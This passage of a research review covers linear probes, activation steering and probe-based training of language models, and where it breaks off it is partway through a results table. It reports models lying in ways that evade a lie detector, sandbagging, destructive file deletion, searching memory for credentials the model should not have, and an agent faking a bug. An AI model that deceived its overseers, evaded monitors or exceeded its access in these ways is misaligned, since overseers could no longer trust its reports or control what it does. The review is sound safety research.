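McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using conversations generated by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and records of tool use. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and their mean AUROC was above 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model, which used about a million times as much computation.

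Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a target dataset to the probes' training improved them, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The team did not give its language-model monitors the same extra training, so it is unclear which kind of monitor would have benefited more. The figures may also be optimistic for both kinds. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the team discarded those it rated as middling in stakes or was unsure about, although a deployed monitor has to handle such cases too.

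McKenzie and colleagues cite *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) as evidence that probes can detect deception reliably across varied datasets. But in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo et al., 2025), accuracy depended heavily on the model. Linear probes trained to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions of those larger models that were trained to reason.

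*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of the records containing falsification at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. If the probe's scores followed the normal curves described earlier, that AUROC would correspond to roughly 70% detection at 1%. The comparison is rough because the study sets its false positive rate per turn and counts detections per record, but it is a reason not to infer a probe's detection rate from its AUROC.

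### What the text already gives away

Besides cost, a more ambitious argument for probes is that they detect things a text monitor cannot. *Telling FIBS* reports mixed results from head-to-head comparisons. In the studies it reviews, probes did at least as well as text monitors at predicting from a chain of thought whether the response would be safe, but access to internals did not help an automated agent auditing models for misalignment.

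A probe may outperform a text monitor only because it makes better use of the visible text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In its ordinary tests, the text often contained direct evidence of the behaviour, such as an instruction in the system prompt or a description in the model's reasoning. Filtering out this evidence, as is already standard when testing text monitors, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

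The study also trained models to misbehave without ever mentioning it, which is where probes were supposed to have the advantage. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, down from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is practically chance. The missing words may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison changes the model as well as the text.

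Individual words can strongly affect a probe's output. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the team deleted "emergency". *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. This shows strong dependence on vocabulary, but losing evidence alone would only reduce AUROC to chance, or 0.5. The edit may therefore have introduced a misleading signal. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that format can have a similar effect on probes meant to show whether a model recognises a test.

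*I’ve Decided to Leak* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. It used a linear probe to predict whether a model would reveal its confidential system prompt. The probe read the activations before the model had written anything and reached an AUROC above 0.90, even on new system prompts and new attacks. A monitor that reads the user's request might also give this early warning, because the request contains the attack, but one that reads only replies could not.

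### Replaying the same conversation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) separated the text from the computation that produced the answer. In the main experiment, four models chose between two answers, without writing any reasoning, to judge whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong. Each model answered once without a hint and once with a hint from the user favouring one answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

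The monitor was a small set of additional weights that switched on after the conversation and could use the stored activations from all layers. To check that it could read internal states, the team added a random vector to the activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitor could distinguish the two cases, even though the text did not show which had occurred.

The team then trained separate monitors on activations from altered replays of the conversations, always using the original behaviour as the label. One replay paraphrased the user's message, another kept the wording but put the exchange into a single message, and a third added a system prompt. Monitors trained on the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the word-for-word replays and 0.87 to 0.91 for the paraphrases. The original activations gave better results in every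 comparison, but never beat the best replay by more than 0.014.

A simple statistic, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities in the run with the hint, did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. If the model gives the hinted answer only a slightly higher probability, it probably would have answered differently without the hint.

The original activations were more useful in cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint made a difference. All the monitors did worse in these cases, with the log-probability baseline losing as much as 0.275 in AUROC, but those trained on the original activations did best, often by a comparatively large margin. The original activations may therefore help mainly when decisions are finely balanced, a benefit that an average over all cases obscures.

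These results limit how much the original run contributes, but don't show that a text monitor would do equally well, because every replay still passed through the model under study and the monitors could use its general dispositions. When the models predicted, unaided, whether they would have changed their answer, they reached only 0.64 to 0.80, though they had no training for the task.

### Labels for intent

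A stronger test would need examples of hidden intent with reliable labels. Labels usually come from a person or language model that judges the text, so they have the same limits as text monitoring. Suppose a model writes 100 deceptive replies and the judge recognises 60 of them. A probe that detected all 100 would appear to make 40 false alarms, while one that merely imitated the judge would get a perfect score.

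Researchers can avoid the judge by telling a model to deceive, but then the probe may learn to detect the instruction. They can also train a model to misbehave silently, as the study of textual evidence did, but a model that acquired the behaviour another way may represent it differently.

A third option is to run the model twice, as in the hint experiment. This gives an objective label, but it requires a known target answer and measures influence rather than intent. The label would be the same whether a model adopted a user's answer to please the user or because it treated the user's opinion as evidence.

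### Causes and later changes

A probe can detect a behaviour accurately without reading anything that causes it. In *AgentDecept*, a probe detected falsification by Gemini with an AUROC of 0.979, but it used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's records afterwards, so those activations could not have caused the falsification.

Accuracy on a fixed set of examples also doesn't predict accuracy after the examples change in response to the monitor. The selected Gemini probe misses 8.6% of plainly worded short attacks and 42.5% of those retold as stories. If attackers switched entirely to stories, its miss rate would rise about fivefold with no change to the probe or the model. Attackers can also search for more effective stories. When Google DeepMind automatically optimised the instructions for the model that rewrote the attacks, the share that got past the monitor and obtained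 a harmful answer rose from 20% to 26%. Training a model against a probe could similarly shift the model's own replies towards ones the probe misses.

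## Steering experiments: does changing the representation change the behaviour?

Researchers can edit a model's activations and let the later layers continue from the new values. If the model then behaves differently, the edit caused the difference. It is harder to find out which part of the edit was responsible, because almost any large enough edit will change the output somehow.

### Three ways to edit an activation

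The simplest operation adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h:

h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes activations towards the concept, and a negative α pushes them away from it. Every activation moves by the same amount, regardless of its starting value. The insurance engineers subtracted (2, −1) to move the typical deceptive text to the honest average. The same edit also moved the typical honest text from (1, 2) to (−1, 3), where it scores −7.5, far below any text in the original data.

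Projecting a direction out removes only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and h·v̂ is how far h extends in that direction. In the example, this again moves the deceptive text from (3, 1) to (1, 2), but it doesn't move the honest text, which has no component along the direction. In real activations, ordinary text rarely has a component of zero. If its component is 5, setting it to zero pushes the activation away from normal.

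A swap exchanges one concept for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, places the source and target directions side by side in a matrix V and computes

c = V⁺h, then h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c contains the amounts of the two directions that together best approximate h. σ swaps these amounts. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) contains 4 of the first and 1 of the second, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 7). After the swap it contains 1 of the first and 4 of the second, with the same remainder, which gives (5, 4, 7).

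### Why a good predictor can be a poor handle

A probe's weights describe how to read a concept from an activation, which may differ from how the activation changes when the concept is present. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 or −1, depending on whether the concept is present, plus some noise, and the second number is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But only the first number differs, on average, between text with the concept and text without it. Pushing the activation along (1, −1) also moves the second number, by the same amount in the opposite direction, which disturbs whatever later layers use that number for.

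Researchers can avoid this by steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations, which in this case is (2, 0). That may still fail. For a small edit, adding αv changes an output quantity o by about

α v·∇o

where ∇o gives the response of o to each number in the activation. This response depends on the later layers, which play no part in fitting a probe or averaging activations. A direction can therefore separate two groups perfectly and still have v·∇o = 0, in which case a small push along it does nothing to o.

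### A probe that triggers a repair

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used a probe to choose a target, then used group averages to push the model's representation towards it. Each prompt paired six nouns with six action words, continued with 256 tokens of code-like filler, and then asked which action word was paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were random on every trial, so a model could not have learned the answer in training.

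After the model answers, the probe reads the activation at the last token and makes its own prediction. If the two agree, the system does nothing. If they disagree, it adds

α‖h‖ × (μ_probe − μ_answer), scaled to length 1

to the activation and reruns the later layers. Each μ is the average activation for one action word, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The main runs used α = 0.5, which makes the push half as long as the activation. Nobody tells the system the correct answer.

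Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 28.0. The table compares the repair with two controls, one that pushed in a random direction with the same strength and one that pushed towards the correct answer instead of the probe's prediction.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers repaired: probe | Random direction | Correct target | Right answers kept: probe |
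|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% → 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% → 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% → 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% → 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

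Random pushes repaired far fewer answers, so the effect depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. The correct-target arm separates two reasons a repair can fail. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct target repaired 94% of wrong answers, compared with only 31% for the probe's target, so the main problem is the probe's accuracy. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the correct target repaired only 18%. A perfect probe would hardly help there, because the direction at that layer has little control over the answer.

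Out of 100 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the repair fixes about 21 of the 68 wrong ones but also makes about 11 of the 32 right ones wrong. All of this damage comes from probe errors, because when the model is right and the target is the correct answer, the two averages are the same and the push is zero.

Ravulapalli and colleagues contrast their result with those of two other 2026 studies, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors but interventions failed to correct them. They did not rerun those tasks, so the difference could come from the task, the layer or the kind of direction. Their own task is artificial and has single-word answers.

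### Editing a description of the activation

A probe detects a concept that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that describes an activation in ordinary prose without requiring anyone to choose a concept first.

The method trains two language models together. The verbaliser receives one activation, which takes the place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

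‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the reconstruction error has no gradient through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the team first trains them on summaries written by another model. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions kept improving. The finished pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

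The objective does not reward true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain false details. According to one description, a text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle. The text was about Korean historical records but did not name that source. The team found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

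To steer the model, the researchers edit the description and pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They subtract the original reconstruction from the edited one, scale the difference to length α‖h‖ and add it to the model's activation. Errors that both reconstructions share should largely cancel.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The paper reports a success rate of roughly half, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a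 cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

An edit that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second test is less open to this objection. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula so that they mentioned a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and every reply was still a number. The edit contained no numbers, so it probably worked by changing something the model computes about the reward.

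The result is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Successful steering also does not prove that the original description was accurate, because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, including text about mice that is unrelated to the activation being studied. Applying the same edit to a description from an unrelated prompt would help show whether the original description mattered.

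### Directions derived from their effect on words

The Jacobian lens starts from the later layers, which probes ignore. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, Anthropic's researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token t affects the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, t′. The average covers all these pairs in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output matrix, which converts final activations into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average across contexts, pushing the activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later.

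Pushing along the direction for "spider" should make the word "spider" more likely, more or less by construction. It is less obvious that this should affect the model's answer when the model uses the concept without writing the word. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the readout at intermediate layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for the "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6.

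On 50 prompts that required an unstated step of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This test could be flawed if the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", so the researchers compared swaps of the concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The concept swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers use the concept to compute the answer.

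A broader test used 16 questions, such as what a country's capital or language is, covering countries, months, animals and numbers. A standard swap gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and a double-strength swap did so in 101. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Number words were also weak in the readout before any edit, so the model may represent them differently.

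The same study provides direct evidence that steering the largest part of a representation can be less effective than steering a smaller part. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, the researchers averaged activations to build a probe direction for the missing concept, then split it in two. The small part combined at most 25 Jacobian-lens directions and carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the large part carried the rest. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the large part. When the researchers swapped the large part but held the small part at its original value, so that later layers could not rebuild it, the success rate fell to 6%.

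A direction can strongly affect one task and have no effect on another. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language, and replaced the component for that language with the component for a different one. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model called a Spanish passage French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was equally visible in the readout for both tasks, so a monitor would have detected the concept without showing which behaviours depended on it.

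### Calm vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test in which the names of the steering vectors were misleading. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers took records of real sessions, cut them off just before such an action, and had an earlier version of the model continue them with different vectors added to its activations.

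Some of the vectors came from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. Adding the vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while adding those for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. Someone relying on the labels would probably have predicted the opposite, and a developer who wanted a more careful assistant might have tried to make it calmer and so made destructive actions more likely.

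Steering seems to have affected destructive actions by changing how often the model stopped to deliberate before acting. Positive vectors made it deliberate less often and negative vectors more often, and in this evaluation deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely. Anthropic suggests a parallel with people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when their mood is low, but this is a guess about the cause of the measured change in deliberation. Without any steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active, and negative ones less active, just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

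Some labels do match a vector's effect on behaviour. Vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which came from prompting the model to play different personalities, reduced destructive actions, as their names suggest. But the experiment was needed to tell which labels were accurate.

The card also describes steering an internal feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code". In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Pushing the feature down made the model stick to ordinary methods. Pushing it up also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate upward push increased the bad behaviour and a stronger one suppressed it.

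Anthropic interprets this to mean that the feature both brings the forbidden action to mind and carries a negative association that can trigger refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent negative, intense emotions, which supports this interpretation, but the similarity is slight. The top three have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

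This case also shows a weakness in the card's summary of its emotion results, which plots the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. A direction that suppresses an action equally when steered either way would score zero and appear to have no effect.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers can also steer a model during training and stop steering once training is over. Chen and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. To find each direction, they prompted a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Across models fine-tuned on different data, the shift in activations along a direction correlated with how strongly the model showed the matching trait, at 0.76 to 0.97.

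The preventative method adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this works because the model no longer needs to shift toward the trait to fit the data. Suppose a training set is easiest to fit with 4 extra units of sycophancy in the activations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces all 4 units itself. If developers add 4 units throughout training, the weights don't need to change to produce them, and the extra sycophancy disappears when the developers stop adding it. If they add only 3, the model learns to produce the remaining 1. If they add 6, it learns to subtract 2. In this simple picture, developers have to add the amount that best fits the data, which they don't know beforehand.

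They could instead fine-tune as usual and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Chen and colleagues found that this also reduced the traits but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Preventative steering preserved those scores better.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes unwanted concepts during training instead of adding them. The method projects the chosen directions out of the activations at every training step. Changes along those directions then cannot affect later layers or reduce the training loss, so the gradient there does not strengthen the concept. The paper tests this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut misaligned answers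 about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task.

Adding a trait during training and removing it both remove the training pressure on the weights to produce more of it. Neither method rewards the model for a low probe score. With concept ablation, however, the model may learn to encode the same information in a direction that the projection does not cover. A probe along the removed direction would not detect this, so developers have to check the behaviour itself.

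Later work on persona vectors supports the basic idea but finds limits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, found that some traits were already present by default, some responded to steering, and others resisted it. For some resistant traits, the usual procedure could not extract a working direction, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked. Pairs of steerable traits could also interfere with each other. The audit therefore concludes that persona vectors do not work like a set of sliders. It does not establish whether its findings hold for other models or after fine-tuning, so it cannot show how widely preventative steering would work.

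Researchers can also use removal to test why training worked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections if someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then behaved more honestly even without an interruption. On a test in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score back to 0.22, while the same removal left the model without this training at 0.25.

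A second test gave a weaker result. Training reduced a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. But the removal also raised the untrained model's score, to 0.48. The gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25, so these directions account for about a quarter of the improvement. The trained model's scores alone would have suggested more than half.

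### Testing a handle before relying on it

The usual control is a random direction of equal length, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. But this control is easy to beat, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction. Adding it therefore moves the activations very little along any direction the model uses.

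A harder control is to use a meaningful direction that should not have the effect. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested a text version of this by putting the probe's prediction into the prompt instead of editing the activation. Their control was a wrong action word in the same format. The wrong word lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average, while the probe's word raised it by 20.5 points. The content of the hint therefore mattered, which a control using random text would have shown less clearly.

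Researchers should also test several steering strengths, because stronger steering is not always more effective, and a strength that works on one model may be harmful on another. In *Legible Failures*, raising the strength from 0.5 to 2 increased the gain in Pythia-1.4B from 43 to 45 points, but cut it from 11 points to 5 in Qwen2.5-7B. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share of right answers that stayed right fell from 86% to 46%.

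A general knowledge test such as MMLU can miss the side effects of steering. The Jacobian-lens researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token of Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to write. Even when they did this across a wide range of layers, scores on MMLU and sentiment classification stayed close to normal. Performance on summarisation, translation and reasoning through an unstated step, however, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The edit was much broader than steering with a typical persona vector, but it shows that an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that steering has left other abilities intact. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, so the damage also depends on the test's format.

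A steering handle also has to work on tasks and models other than those used to choose it. *Legible Failures* selects the best layer separately for each model. In a second implementation with a fixed layer and strength, the probe's direction still repaired 25–59% of wrong answers in four Pythia models, compared with 7–14% for a random direction. In four small models from other families, it repaired at most 19%. Even with the correct target, the edit repaired only 13–38% in those models, so a more accurate probe could not have made up for the badly placed edit.

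## Training experiments that read the signal from a frozen model

Two other studies use a probe's output in training, which preventative steering and concept ablation do not. Both read the output from a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can evade the probe only through the text it writes. In one study, many runs ended with a model that lied almost all the time and evaded the detector. In the other, the trained model made fewer false claims.

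### A lie detector that helps label data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a way to reduce the cost of human checking in preference training, where labellers choose the better of two replies. Labellers careful enough to recognise lies are expensive, while cheaper ones miss lies and may prefer them, because a lie can sound better than the truth. A developer could pay for a few thousand careful labels, train a probe on them, and then use a careful labeller only when the probe flags a reply.

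The test used a new dataset of 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. Each prompt contains the relevant facts, and a reply counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts them. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

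The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It was trained on 5% of the examples and reached an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers could adjust its threshold to set the share of lies it caught.

They labelled another 58,500 pairs with a formula that stands in for human labellers. A lie that the detector misses is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that it catches −1. The formula then picks the preferred reply at random, choosing the lie with probability

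e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

An undetected lie wins 73% of the time. With a gap of two points, a detected lie should win 12% of the time, but the paper gives 5%, which would fit a gap of three points.

The team trained models on these labels with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the fixed pairs and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first trains a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The language model then writes eight replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

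With GRPO, over 85% of replies were deceptive once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, the share of deceptive replies rose gradually as detection worsened but stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. In three runs that the paper examines more closely, the model lied on 8% of prompts after GRPO with a 95% detection rate, 93% after GRPO with a 57% detection rate, and 15% after DPO with an 82% detection rate.

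The location of GRPO's sharp rise is uncertain, because an appendix puts it nearer 60% than 70%. The DPO result should be compared with Llama's rate before any of this training, when it lied on 22% of prompts, often when the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. A rate just under 25% would therefore be no improvement.

### When lying pays

If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model cannot tell which ones, a lie earns on average

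−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only when the detection rate, t, is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, a lie would earn −0.1 on average, so a model that lied without regard to the detector would do much better by telling the truth.

The same formula shows why a developer might want the detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. The scheme needs 18,000 careful labels, including those used to train the detector. If the developer instead assigned 18,000 labels at random, only 15% of the lies would be checked, and lying would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 (the paper prints 1.475). With the detector, lying earns 2 − 3 × 0.80 = −0.4, as long as the model does not adapt.

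The GRPO models adapted to the detector. At a 70% detection rate, the detector misses only 30% of the lies in the dataset, but a model must choose lies that it misses more than two thirds of the time for lying to increase its expected reward. Cundy and Gleave found that the deceptive models evaded the detector used for their labels with very high probability, so they had probably learned which kinds of lie it misses.

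This arithmetic is only a guide, because the language model never received the 2, 1 and −1 directly. It received grades from the reward model, which had learned from noisy choices between replies. A reward model that couldn't distinguish detected from undetected lies should still give a similar break-even point. Lies would win 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t of the comparisons it learned from, which is more than half only when t is below 38%, or below 34% with the paper's figure of 5% in place of 12%. But a reward model also makes errors on unfamiliar text, and some of these could give lies higher grades for reasons unrelated to the detector.

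A second reward model, trained on the point values, provides more direct evidence. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detection rate was 70%, and 35% when the rate was 88%. One reason for the decline is that a better detector leaves fewer undetected lies to learn from, about 17,550 at a rate of 70% and 5,850 at 90%. As the detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of deceptive replies fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's recognition of these lies alone can explain such a steep drop.

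According to the appendix, models trained with the better-informed reward model became honest only above a detection rate of about 75%, compared with 60% for the ordinary reward model. More capable reward models might therefore need more accurate detectors. Detectors improve with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion, but it is unclear whether this would offset the effect of better reward models. Training runs at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

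One test prompt shows how a reply can evade the detector. A virtual museum has made up an exhibit about a company's environmental record, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified it. The dataset's lie that third-party audits have verified the achievements received a deception score above 0.9999. A GRPO-trained model wrote that the exhibit was based on public reports and that no independent verification was required. That reply scored 0.0006. In another sample, the model admitted that no audit had taken place but still presented the claims as the company's published goals.

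Such half-truths make the deception rate depend partly on the judge. The judge here was GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The detector was also still somewhat useful. Many of the deceptive model's replies scored below the threshold but well above the dataset's truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms.

### Exploration and the KL penalty

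Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the two algorithms to exploration. DPO trains the model on one prewritten lie per prompt, so the model has little chance to learn which features of a lie help it evade the detector. It can learn that labellers prefer lies more often as detection worsens, which fits the gradual rise in deception. With GRPO, the model writes eight responses of its own to each prompt. If a vaguer response gets a higher reward, vague responses become more common in the next batch, and the model can gradually move to wording that appears nowhere in the dataset. GRPO also differs from DPO in using a separate reward model, whose errors the language model could exploit.

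The KL penalty limits this process. With a detection rate of about 68%, roughly 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05. Deception fell towards zero as β increased. At about 91% detection, β mattered much less. The penalty encouraged honesty because the reference model rarely lied. With a dishonest reference model, it would encourage lying.

Weak penalties also produced strange text. At β = 0.001, every reply opened with the same stock phrasing about responding with caution and citing initial reports, which anyone reading a few samples would notice. At the default of 0.1, replies were varied and fluent. A moderate penalty may therefore allow evasion that is harder to spot. Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularisation but question whether it is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller penalties.

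They also tried penalising every flagged reply without asking a careful labeller. In the main setting this would save 48,600 careful labels, and the results were similar for detection rates between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, deception appeared to rise again. At those rates the detector also flags many truthful replies, and penalising them makes the labels reveal more about how the detector works. The result is preliminary and comes largely from one run with an unusually high rate of lying.

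### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to correct false claims in long factual answers. Grading this task takes a lot of resources, so they wanted a reward that required fewer.

Gemma first answered about 21,000 questions several times each, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted almost 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web, checking each claim twice. The team kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. About 23% of the claims were unsupported. The team then asked Gemma to deal with those claims, had Gemini grade the attempts, and trained four probes on the results.

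| Probe | What it predicts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before it | Finds claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Flags claims |
| Correction | Which of five outcomes a correction has, from fixing the error to repeating it | Supplies the reward |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim, withdraws the wrong one or withdraws nothing | Supplies the reward |

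When the classification probe estimates at least a 0.7 probability that a claim is unsupported, a separate prompt presents the claim to Gemma again, saying that a student wrote it and a grader has questioned it. Gemma can maintain, correct or retract the claim. Before training, only 15% of its corrections of unsupported claims fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim.

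Retracting is easier than correcting, so the reward favours corrections. If p is the relevant probe's probability of success, then

correction: R = p, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95

retraction: R = 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ limited to between 0.1 and 0.95

A correction that replaces the claim with something too vague earns at most 0.65. λ starts at zero and changes after each step by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), which pushes the model towards 40% retractions and 60% corrections. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, a correction earns 0.8 and a retraction earns 0.455. If 60% of the replies are retractions, λ then rises to 0.14.

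The original Gemma also screens the text. Unreadable or badly formatted replies get a reward of −0.2. Replies get zero reward if they are vague, mention the grading setup, or do something other than the action they declare. These checks block some easy ways to get a high probe score.

Training lasted 360 steps, with 32 attempts at each flagged claim. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 kept the model close to a reference model that the team updated every 192 steps. The trained model could therefore drift further from the original Gemma than it could have with a fixed reference, but the reward probes still read the original Gemma's activations.

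### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims. Averages over three training runs show how many remained at each stage.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model writing by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
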